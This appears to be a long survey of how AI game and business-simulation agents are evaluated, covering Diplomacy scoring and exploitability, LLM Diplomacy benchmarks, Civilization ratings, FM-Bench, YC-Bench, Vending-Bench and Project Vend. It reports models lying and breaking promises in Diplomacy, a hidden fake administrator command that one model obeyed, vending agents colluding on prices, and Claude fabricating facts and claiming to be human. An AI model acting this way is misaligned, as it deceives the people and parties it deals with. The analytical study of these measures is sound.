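If a game ends with three players holding 14, 10 and 10 supply centers, sum-of-squares scoring gives the leader 196/396 = 49.5% and the others 25.3% each. Scoring the same game as an equal draw gives each of the three 33.3%.

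The scoring rule also changes which moves are good. If three players hold 17, 16 and 1 centers, the leader gets 33.3% under draw-size scoring, and would get 50% if the second player eliminated the third. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the leader gets 289/546 = 52.9%, and the same elimination would reduce this to 50%. An agent trained for one rule can therefore make moves that look like mistakes under the other.

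Gray and colleagues trained their agent, SearchBot, for sum-of-squares scoring, then entered it in games on a public website where the hosts chose the scoring rule and mostly preferred draw-size scoring. SearchBot averaged 26.6% under the hosts' rules and would have averaged 30.9% if the same games had been scored by sum-of-squares. Anthony and colleagues used a different rule, which gives 1 for a win and an equal share to everyone who survives about 80 game-years. Percentages from Diplomacy experiments with different scoring rules are therefore not directly comparable.

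### One agent among six copies of another

Because Diplomacy has no known best play to compare against, researchers usually test an agent by putting it in a game with six copies of another agent. A score above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, means the agent does better than the copies.

SearchBot starts from a *blueprint*, a neural network that imitates 46,148 human games. Each turn, it considers the most likely orders for every player, assumes that everyone will follow the blueprint from the next turn on, and repeatedly adjusts all seven players' choices to reduce their regret. It then plays its own orders from the result. The method comes from poker, and its two-player guarantee doesn't apply here, but Gray and colleagues found that it still approached an equilibrium within this simplified one-turn game.

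They compared SearchBot with its own blueprint, with DipNet (an earlier imitator of human play) and with BRBot, which plays an approximate best response to the blueprint.

| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six blueprints | Among six BRBots | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 11.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Blueprint | 20.2% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
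| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

BRBot does better than SearchBot against the two imitators, but SearchBot does better when it and BRBot play each other. As in rock-paper-scissors, the agent that does best against weak opponents is not the hardest to beat.

Anthony and colleagues found a sharper version of this problem. They trained agents with three methods, which all started by imitating human games and then repeatedly learned replies to earlier versions of the agent. *Iterated best response* (IBR) learns a reply to the latest version, while FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 learn replies to an average of the past versions.

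| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six FPPI-2 agents |
|---|---|---|
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 12.7% |

The two columns rank the methods in opposite orders, and the differences are larger than the half-point margin of error. According to the paper's text, FPPI-2 did best against every opponent, but the paper's results show that it did worst of the three among agents that imitate people. An evaluator choosing an agent to play with people would have chosen wrongly by looking only at games among trained agents.

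### Strangers and exploiters

Imitators only approximate human players, so Gray and colleagues had SearchBot play 116 anonymous games on the website. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. Its score of 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points) was clearly above the human average of 14.3%. SearchBot ranked 17th of 1,128 no-press players on the site's rating system, which is related to Elo.

This is good evidence that SearchBot beat the people who were on that site at the time. Gray and colleagues point out that people might learn to exploit an agent they meet often, so they also estimated its exploitability. They define this as the average amount that one player could gain by deviating when everyone else follows the agent's policy $\pi$:

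$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\left[\max_{\pi_i'} v_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - v_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the score of country $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy of the other six. Seven copies average 14.3%, so if an attacker averages 40%, exploitability is at least 25.7 percentage points.

Anthony and colleagues built attackers that sample possible orders each turn, try them against sampled orders for the other six players, and choose the ones that lead to the best estimated position. The strongest attacker scored 48% against six copies of its victim. During training, the agents' results against a mixed pool of trained agents improved steadily, but the strongest attack remained about as successful, so the rising win rate did not show that the agents were becoming harder to exploit.

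Gray and colleagues could not train an attacker against SearchBot, which needs at least a minute per turn, so they trained a fast network to imitate it and attacked the imitation. The attacker scored at least 42% against the imitation and at least 54% against the blueprint. They argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its imitation, which plays worse. That is plausible, but the attacker did not play SearchBot, so the 42% is a lower bound only for the imitation.

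Two human experts, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, did play the real agent. Between them they played 35 games against six copies of each of three agents, and averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. They always faced SearchBot last, after practicing on the other two, which makes their low score against it more convincing.

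Still, 35 games are a small sample, and strong humans played KataGo for years without exploiting its weakness in Go. The design also tests only one kind of attack, a single player against six SearchBots. The six have the same habits and may work well together, so the experts' 5.7% partly reflects how hard it is to break into that group. Neither the experts nor the trained attackers tested a lone SearchBot among six people who recognize it and unite against it.

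### The same method with two players and with seven

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, came close to a controlled test of what carries over. They trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, France against Austria. When they extended the method to the full seven-player game, the agent learned conventions incompatible with those of agents trained on human play. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the game has several equilibria, and concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play.

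The two-player and seven-player versions of Diplomacy use the same map and movement rules. The two-player version is zero-sum, so an agent that finds any equilibrium can safely play against an unfamiliar opponent. With seven players, however, self-play can lead to an equilibrium that no human group uses.

In a simplified example, players can show friendly intent by supporting a neighbor's unit or by moving their own units away from the border. If all seven use the first signal, each averages 14.3%. If a newcomer uses the second, the others misunderstand and attack it, and it averages 5%. A lone user of the first signal among six users of the second also averages 5%. Both conventions are equilibria. Testing one agent of either type among six copies of the other would therefore give 5%, but neither result would show that the newcomer plans badly.

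By contrast, SearchBot scored 51.1% among six DipNets, and DipNet scored 0.7% among six SearchBots. SearchBot clearly outplayed DipNet whichever agent had the majority, so it is reasonable to call SearchBot stronger. Running the test in both directions is therefore an easy way to tell a difference in skill from a clash of conventions.

Games among copies of one agent cannot reveal the problem, because seven copies average one seventh, or 14.3%, under either convention. Gray and colleagues checked whether SearchBot's searches reached incompatible equilibria. Independent searches of the same position gave compatible results, but they all started from the same blueprint policy, learned from human games, so they were unlikely to reach different conventions.

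The next agent, Diplodocus, addressed this with a training objective that rewards a higher score but subtracts a penalty for departing from a model of human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged higher scores than every participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third under an Elo model.

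In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy player Zijlstra recalls that Diplodocus opened as a naval power with Germany, which people traditionally play as a land power. Zijlstra thinks Diplodocus raised the standard of no-press play, but still avoids its full German opening because that opening stakes everything on one alliance. An evaluator can't look up a fixed value for an opening like this, because its success depends on whether the chosen ally cooperates.

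### What winning measures

Meta's Cicero was the first agent to play the full game, including negotiation, at a human level. It combined a language model with a planner for its moves. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero's average score was 25.8% over 40 anonymous games in an online league, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

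Cicero's league score is strong evidence of skill at Diplomacy as a whole but weaker evidence of skill at negotiation, which is why many researchers chose the game. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's negotiation in two dozen games with people, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. They also put the messages into a formal notation that separates talk about moves from other talk. Cicero usually outplayed the people, but it had trouble deceiving and persuading them.

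One way to measure how much negotiation contributes is to bar one agent from negotiating. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperate to Compete*, using a four-player conquest game based on Risk that they designed to need less planning than Diplomacy. The agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. The other three players could still make deals with each other, so part of the loss may come from being left out of those deals rather than from losing the use of any skill at persuasion.

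*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used a better control by comparing games with normal messages, no messages and random messages. Seven copies of one language model did best with normal messages, so the content of the messages mattered, not just the ability to send them.

Their test used Welfare Diplomacy, a variant by Mukobi and colleagues (2023) that lasts a fixed number of years and has no single winner. After each winter, players receive *welfare points* equal to their centers minus their units, so a player with five centers and two units gets three points. Players try to maximize their own total, which means neighbors who trust each other can both gain by disarming.

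This gives evaluators a maximum group score, which standard Diplomacy lacks. The seven players can hold at most 34 centers between them, so they can earn at most 34 points a year, and a group that earns 17 has reached half the maximum. But this maximum applies only to the group. The best number of units for one player still depends on what its neighbors will do, because a player without units is easy to invade.

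Changing the goal also changes what counts as a good agent. An agent that conquers 18 centers with 18 units wins standard Diplomacy but would earn no points that year in Welfare Diplomacy. Results within Welfare Diplomacy also depend on the measure chosen. When Mohammed and colleagues made players communicate through translation software, average welfare stayed fairly stable, while the number of failed orders and contested provinces varied much more.

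### Language models as France

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. In their benchmark, the tested model always plays France, and Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, plays the other six countries. Each model plays 20 games, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and the games stop in 1925. Fixing the country and the opponents reduces the noise. The score is

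$$Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + (Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

where $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year of elimination, or 1925 for a survivor, and $SC$ is the number of centers. Only winners get the last term, which rewards an early win. The published averages imply that years count from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with one center therefore scores 26, one that survives with 16 scores 41, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Sum-of-squares scoring would give the survivor with one center almost nothing, while here it gets about half as much as the early winner.

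OpenAI's o3 had the highest average of the 12 models with published scores, at 41.2, and gemma-3-12b had the lowest, at 29.4. The top six scored between 38.1 and 41.2, with margins of error of about 3 points, so their order is uncertain. These models are from 2025 or earlier and are far behind the leading ones of late 2026.

The scores have a correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. The correlation is some evidence that the test isn't broken. But Shadarevian and colleagues treated the same leaderboard as a rival explanation, because a game that only reproduces its ranking adds no information about strategy. The correlation also leaves 58% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and without another measure of skill at Diplomacy, nobody can say how much of that is skill and how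 much is noise.

Duffy and colleagues also ran two of the best models without messages. In the full game, o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, but without messages it had a statistically significant lead of 3.1. They suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it reluctant to take their territory, but there is too little data to support this. The 2.45-point change in the lead has a standard error of about 2.7, calculated from the published p-values, so it could easily be chance.

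Instructions had a much larger effect. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 when prompted to attack and to treat holding still as a wasted turn. The main benchmark used plain prompts for every model, which is fair, but it means the scores partly measure how passive a model is by default.

The fixed opponents also limit what readers can infer from the score. In one game described by Duffy and colleagues, Kimi-K2 threatened a weak Italy, got what it had demanded and invaded anyway. In another, it played Turkey against a Russia controlled by o3, handed over Constantinople when it could have defended it, and was eliminated two years later. These are only two games, but they show that a model's play against six copies of Devstral-Small may be a poor guide to its play against stronger opponents.

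Success at persuasion can have the same problem. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues made all six other countries Turkey's enemies and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations. One of the six methods they tested was a fake administrator's command hidden in a message. It improved relations about as often as the most successful form of ordinary persuasion, and by more than twice as much. If we measured only the change in relations, this would count as excellent diplomacy, even though it worked because the other model followed instructions it should have ignored.

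### Counting lies and broken promises

Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, an article that Duffy wrote in 2025, announced that the most successful models had learned to "lie, deceive, and betray". To test such a claim, an evaluator has to count lies. Duffy and colleagues did it in three steps, using eight games for each of four models:

1. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, reads France's messages and marks any promises. It sorts them into promises of defense, neutrality, attack and support. If there are several possible promises, only the one with the highest confidence counts.
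2. A second copy of GPT-4o compares the promise with France's next set of orders and decides whether France kept it. Failing to act counts as breaking a promise.
3. The betrayal rate is the share of promises broken.

The last column below combines each model's four rates according to how often it made each kind of promise.

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
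| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% | 51% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% | 46% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% | 34% |

In these figures, models that betrayed more did not consistently score higher. Kimi-K2 had the highest betrayal rate and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, but their benchmark scores were almost equal (40.6 and 39.5). Mistral-Small broke nearly half its promises and scored only 31.1. Four models are too few to rule out a relation between betrayal and score.

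All four models broke promises of attack and support most often. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging sense of strategic cost, in which models keep the promises that restrict them least. A simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and with the plain prompt nearly 59% of Mistral-Small's orders were to hold. To keep a promise of support, a model must correctly write the kind of order that language models most often get wrong. The software replaces unusable orders with holds, so a model that tries to keep its promise but makes a notation error may appear to have broken it deliberately.

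An evaluator could separate these explanations by replaying the same turn many times with and without the promise. Duffy and colleagues already use such replays to test prompts. If a model keeps its promise to leave a neighbor alone in 90% of replays, but also leaves the neighbor alone in 85% of replays without the promise, then the promise has raised the rate by only 5 percentage points.

The mix of promises can also change which model looks less reliable. Kimi-K2 has a higher overall betrayal rate than Mistral-Small (51% versus 46%), partly because nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises concern attacks, which all the models often fail to carry out. If Mistral-Small made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and broke each kind at its present rate, its overall rate would be 55%, higher than Kimi-K2's. If Kimi-K2 instead made Mistral-Small's mix, its rate would be 52%, still higher than Mistral-Small's.

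The judge also introduces its own errors. It is told to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so it could record a rejected proposal as a promise and then as a betrayal. It also counts conditional promises, but a player who offers help in return for help breaks no promise by withholding it when the other side does not deliver. On 50 test messages, three copies of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, but the published agreement score of 0.5 implies that they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance. Copies of one model can also agree because they make the same mistake.

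Such errors add bias as well as noise. Suppose the judge mislabels 15% of kept promises as broken and 15% of broken ones as kept. A model that breaks 20% of its promises would then appear to break 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 29%, while one that breaks 60% would appear to break 57%. The more honest model would look worse than it is, and the gap between the two would shrink from 40 points to 28.

The count also misses some lies. It leaves out a false warning that Italy is about to attack, because the warning contains no promise, and a false promise about next year, because the judge considers only the next set of orders. A broken promise may also not be a lie, since the player may have meant it and then changed plans.

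To distinguish lies from changes of plan, researchers need evidence of what the player intended when it sent the message. O'Neill and colleagues looked for deception in the agents' private reasoning and counted kept agreements separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for a mixed group of language models, but it also kept more of its agreements (77.7% compared with 70.2%). Researchers who judged honesty only by broken promises would therefore rank Gemini above the mixed group, even though it deceived more often.

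*When Agents Lie* goes further by making each agent record a private plan, then a public announcement and then an action. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the actions that departed from the announcement were already in the private plan, so these were planned lies. However, the procedure itself may encourage such lies. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed all mention of deception and strategy from the prompts in a resource-gathering game. They still found deception in 28.65% of messages among agents whose goals were fully aligned and in 21.65% among competitors. Agents with the same goals have little obvious reason to lie to each other, so the result raises the question of what the measure counts as deception.

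Duffy and colleagues' software has a similar feature. After each negotiation, it prompts the model to summarize what it agreed to and say whether it intends to keep the agreement. An evaluator could use the answers to tell planned lies from failed attempts to keep it, but the question may also lead the model to consider breaking it.

Lies can be easier to measure than best play because the sender can sometimes say whether a message was a lie. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) had human Diplomacy players mark each message as true or false when they sent it. An evaluator could run an automated judge on those messages and count its errors. A further test on language models could use scripted players that break a known share of their promises, some on purpose and some through faulty orders, to see whether the judge can distinguish the two.

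## Persistent worlds and simulated businesses

Each game of Diplomacy starts from the same position, so an evaluator who doubts a result can run another game, but a company or an online world continues from wherever earlier decisions left it. Researchers now test AI agents in simulations of such worlds, where an agent might run a country or a football club over hundreds of turns, though nobody has computed the best play for any of these simulations.

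### What changes when the world carries on

The effects of early decisions compound. Suppose one company loses half its capital in the first month and then grows as fast as its rival, while another avoids that loss but grows about 1% less each month. After 69 months, both have about half as much as the rival, although one made a single early mistake and the other did slightly worse every month.

Long runs are also expensive, so evaluators can afford only a few. One run may contain 400 decisions, but they are not 400 independent tests, because each depends on the ones before it. If each agent's final score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true difference between two agents is 5 points, an evaluator would need about 63 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The business benchmarks described below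 use three or five runs of each agent.

A business can also have several goals, such as profit now and growth later, whereas a chess player just wants to win. The benchmark's designer has to decide how much each goal counts, and different weights can produce different rankings.

A final score can also hide how an agent reached it, and measures meant to reveal this need checking too. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents worked together in an online role-playing world, for example by mining ore and forging swords from it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded at 52.0% of the tasks. To measure how much of each team's work mattered, the researchers used a language model to trace which actions led to each success. The average share was 0.320, and they concluded that less than a third of all actions contributed.

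That conclusion is too pessimistic, because failed tasks count as zero in the average. Among successful tasks, the average share must have been about 0.320/0.520 = 62%. The same calculation gives 57% to 65% for the other three models. Most of the differences between models on this measure therefore come from their success rates, although the researchers wanted to measure more than success.

### Estimating who is winning at Civilization

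In the Civilization games, players build rival nations over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, including conquest, science and culture. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a game of Civilization VI in which an AI agent had the dominant trade network and allies on every border, while French culture had been spreading through the map's cities for about a hundred turns. The agent recognised the threat too late, destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons and still lost to France. An evaluator who compared trade halfway through the game would have picked the wrong winner.

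*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more careful interim measure for Civilization V. Seven language models played in 307 games with eight players each. A language model chose which kind of victory to pursue, which technologies and policies to adopt, and settings such as how much weight to give to attack. The game's built-in AI then moved the units. That AI also competed as a separate player, and it played 194 games against copies of itself to provide more data.

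A game takes about a day to run and has one winner, so Chen and colleagues also score the play along the way:

1. Each turn, they record 23 features of every player's position, such as its cities, technologies and votes in the world congress.
2. They train a neural network on finished games to estimate each player's chance of winning from that turn's features.
3. They average each player's estimates over the game, with more weight on later turns, and compare the result with the strongest player's.
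4. They adjust for the strengths of the nation each player had, then convert the standings into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, as Game Arena does with wins.

The researchers tested whether the network's estimates predict the outcome of games it had not trained on. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that an eventual winner has a higher estimate than an eventual loser. Log loss penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. It is 2.3 when an eventual winner was given a 10% chance and 0.1 when it was given 90%.

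| Estimate | Ranking accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% for every player | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| The game's own score | 0.825 | 0.291 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.260 |
| Neural network, with language-model games kept apart from the rest | 0.844 | 0.278 |

The game's own score alone provides about three-quarters of the network's improvement over giving every player an equal chance. But the score mainly predicts conquest and often misses players who win by other means.

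Another check compared seven estimators, whose ratings of the agents had an average rank correlation of 0.925. The estimators learned from the same games and may share errors, as chess engines can, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers also found that the network relied on growth, score and influence, but little on the current state of a player's wars and army, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score already reflects military power and that a snapshot of one turn doesn't show how a campaign develops. If so, the network may undervalue an agent that is preparing for war.

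In 146 of 551 games (26.5%), the player with the best average estimate did not win. The researchers correct for this by moving the winner to the top, but the ten highest-rated agents stay in the same order without the correction. This interim measure therefore seems fairly safe for ranking agents, even though it often disagrees with the result of a single game.

The estimates still don't measure how good a position is under best play. A 60% chance means that players in similar positions won 60% of these games. If all the players neglect the same strong plan, the network will undervalue positions that favour it.

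### What the Civilization ratings show

None of the language models clearly beat the built-in AI, which is rated 1500. The best four agents scored between 1491 and 1503. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the result does not cover the leading models of late 2026. An agent that chose technologies and policies at random scored 1339. The Elo formula implies that even this agent should finish ahead of the built-in AI about 28% of the time, presumably because the same program handles tactics for both.

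The setup changed the ratings almost as much as the choice of model did. In one version, a weaker language model summarised the reports on cities, armies and events. This raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99.

Some ratings settled after 20 to 30 games, while others needed 50 to 60. Qwen 3.5's rating started near 1550 and ended near 1425, so a short test would have overrated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only 28 games in each setup, and each game without summaries cost about $52.

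Besides wins, Chen and colleagues measure how long each agent pursues each kind of victory, how firmly it sticks to one, and when it changes course. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a science victory, or 78% with summaries. Most language models changed their target two to six times per game, usually when they were already losing, while the built-in AI changed its target about 20 times. Each model showed similar patterns in both setups, so these seem to be stable habits.

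It is harder to tell whether the habits are good or bad. MiniMax M2.5 has a rating of 1713 in the 15 cases where it mainly pursued diplomacy (another passage gives 1660). This might mean that the model should pursue diplomacy more often, or that it does so mainly when its position already favours diplomacy. To find out which, an evaluator could load the same saved game many times and assign the model's target at random.

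### Reference points for a simulated business

Business simulations produce a natural score, such as money, but the score means little without something to compare it with. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FM-Bench*, provide several reference points. An agent runs a football club for 20 simulated years, in which it trades players, negotiates contracts and invests in facilities. It makes decisions at 340 to 400 stops and can carry information between them only in a notebook. For a completed run in which all the quantities are positive, the score is

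$$18\ln\left(1+\frac{H}{60}\right) + 10\ln\left(1+\frac{V}{40}\right) + 6\ln\left(1+\frac{M}{80}\right)$$

where $H$ is honours points (100 for a league title and 20 for a top-four finish), $V$ is the growth in the club's net worth after inflation, and $M$ is the value of its squad. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so the first title is worth 17.7 points and the second 8.7. If the board fires the agent, it can restart up to three times at a reduced score.

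The table gives results from three worlds in which the agent competed with 15 scripted clubs.

| Manager | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Script that can read hidden information | 95.5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 13.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 22.7 |
| Careful script without hidden information | 17.1 | 12.3 |
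| Does nothing | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Acts at random | −17.2 | 2.5 |

Six first-time players also played one run each. Two completed the run, scoring 74.6 and 60.0, and the other four lost their jobs and scored below 6. Their scores are a reference for beginners rather than experienced players.

Claude Fable 5 reached 95% of the score of the top script, which knows each player's true ability and the lowest price each seller will accept. The script is only a good set of rules, so a better manager could beat it, and Fable's percentage doesn't show how close its play came to the best possible. Wang and colleagues calculate that no run could exceed about 145 points, but that limit is too loose to be a useful target. The logarithms in the score also make gaps look smaller. A club with 1,400 honours points, which Fable reached in one run, would need about four more titles to close the 4.6-point gap to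 the script through titles alone.

Wang and colleagues set the weights in the score by testing them on the scripts. They accepted a change only if the scores still ranked, from lowest to highest, random play, doing nothing, the careful script and the script with hidden information. This is a sensible use of anchors, but the order of the scripts in the table therefore can't count as independent evidence for the score.

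A shorter test would have ranked the models very differently. In the first of the three worlds, the order after five years had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the final order, and the order after 15 years had a correlation of 0.78. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five and ten years but finished 12th of 15. Most models were close together after five years, so small differences could easily change the early order.

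The fixed end date affects what the score rewards. Models that reduced long-term investment near the end tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.58 across 15 models). Claude Fable 5 cut its investments in facilities and young players from 2.4 per season to 0.8 in the last four years. That makes sense if the world ends in year 20, but it could harm a club that continues. An evaluator could check this by having a standard script run each club for another five years before scoring it.

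Changing the opponents also changed the ranking. Wang and colleagues put the 15 models and the careful script in a single shared league. Claude Fable 5 came first again, with 76.3 points, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth among the models. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published scores, is 0.58. The shared league ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the difference is luck. Fable won only four of the league's 20 titles, and at least ten models won one, so counting titles would have made the result look much closer.

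*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score, which is the money an agent has left after running a startup for a simulated year. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees. The benchmark compares agents with a script that always accepts the best-paid job and assigns everyone to it. This is a poor strategy because about a third of clients secretly increase the work after the agent accepts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the 12 models, at $1.27 million over three runs. One of those runs ended with $750,000, so the other two averaged about $1.53 million. Across all models, 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy.

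Some of the failures may come from the prompt, which tells agents to run several tasks at once when possible, even though employees who divide their time finish each task more slowly. Claude Opus 4.6 learned to work on one task at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down the same rule but averaged seven tasks at once, and it went bankrupt in two of three runs. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and action, but Sonnet may also have been following the prompt. Memory settings also affected results. GPT-5.4 Mini ended with 123% more funds when it could see its last 30 turns instead of 20.

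### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, created Vending-Bench to test whether a language model could run a simulated vending machine for a long time. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the score is the money left after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. An unsigned summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that agents start with $500 and pay $2 a day. The score has no maximum, so the best result so far is the usual reference point.

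An agent's balance does not show whether it earned the money acceptably. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. The models began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Price-fixing is generally illegal between real companies, but income from it adds to the balance like any other income.

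Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the task in the real world. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while people restocked the fridge. It found unusual products and refused dangerous requests, but the shop lost money.

Some of Claude's failures in the office shop resembled those in Vending-Bench, where, according to He and colleagues, models had fallen into repetitive loops, invented facts and made legal threats. Claude told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation with a supplier's employee, threatened to find another supplier when someone corrected it, and then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer.

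Other failures depended on customers who could bargain. Employees persuaded Claude to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It agreed that a 25% employee discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were employees and said it would stop, but was offering discounts again within days. It also ignored a customer's offer to pay $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Vending-Bench's simulated customers responded to prices but did not negotiate by chat, so even a perfect score there could not have ruled out these failures.

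Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

New problems appeared when people made unexpected requests, which a simulation's designer would have had to think of in advance. The agents nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law bans. They also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and, after a dubious vote, announced that another employee was the company's chief executive.

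A second agent, added to act as chief executive, was supposed to stop the shop giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price. Measuring only discounts and free items would therefore have overstated how much the agent helped. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of it.

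No one can say how much of the shop's improvement came from better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and the employees who shopped there grew tired of pressing for discounts. The shop also ran only one version at a time, so its results don't show whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly. To find out, Andon Labs would need to run several models in both the shop and the simulation, with similar customers. With enough paired results, evaluators could also correct the simulated scores statistically.

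Vending-Bench 2 added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, partly based on lessons from real shops. Real trials can therefore improve a simulation by showing what it leaves out, even when there are too few trials to validate its scores.

### Percentiles and the best result so far

When an evaluator has many tasks and no optimum for any of them, a plain average can favour specialists. DeepMind faced this problem in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world with a vast number of generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes how its researchers compared agents:

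1. They divided an agent's score on each task by an estimate of good play, calculated from agents they had already trained.
2. They sorted these normalised scores and recorded the percentiles from 0 (the worst task) to 50 (the median).
3. They ranked one agent above another only if it was at least as good at every one of these percentiles and better at some.

Suppose agent A's normalised scores on five tasks are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and agent B's are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1. Both average 0.52. A ranks higher because its two lowest scores are higher than B's two lowest, and the medians are equal. B's two perfect scores don't count because the comparison stops at the median.

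This method sometimes gives no ranking, which can be less misleading than ranking by average. In FM-Bench, Claude Fable 5 has a higher average than Kimi K2.6. But Fable's published mean, standard deviation and score in the first world imply that its worst run scored about 85 at most, while all three of Kimi's runs scored above 88. Fable has the better median and Kimi has the better worst result, so neither ranks above the other.

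The scores still depend on the agents used for normalisation. If the best known score on a task is 10 and a new agent gets 20, every earlier agent's normalised score on that task halves. The lowest percentile is less sensitive to this, because a value above zero means the agent earned something on every task, whichever reference score is used.

Some training methods use a similar reference to estimate regret, so that they can give an agent the tasks where it has the most to gain. One common estimate is the agent's best result so far on a task minus the result it now predicts. *No Regrets* (Rutherford et al., 2024) tested such estimates in mazes and simulated robot navigation, where an agent either succeeds or fails. The estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than true regret, and the methods spent much of the training on tasks the agent had already mastered.

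An example shows one way that the best result so far can mislead. Suppose success is possible on all three of these tasks and scores 1:

| Agent's success rate | True regret | Best result so far minus expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is zero both for a task that the agent has never solved and for one that it always solves. Rutherford and colleagues instead chose tasks by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and this improved training. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. But it does not estimate regret either, since it is also zero in both cases.

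The failure matters less for ranking agents. If an evaluator subtracts each agent's score from the same reference, the order stays the same however poor the reference is. But a poor reference distorts estimates of how much agents can still improve. In Vending-Bench, an agent $1,000 behind the best run could be much further behind good play. Luck adds an error in the other direction, because the best of many runs may score higher than any strategy could average.

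### Scoring decisions by accumulated evidence

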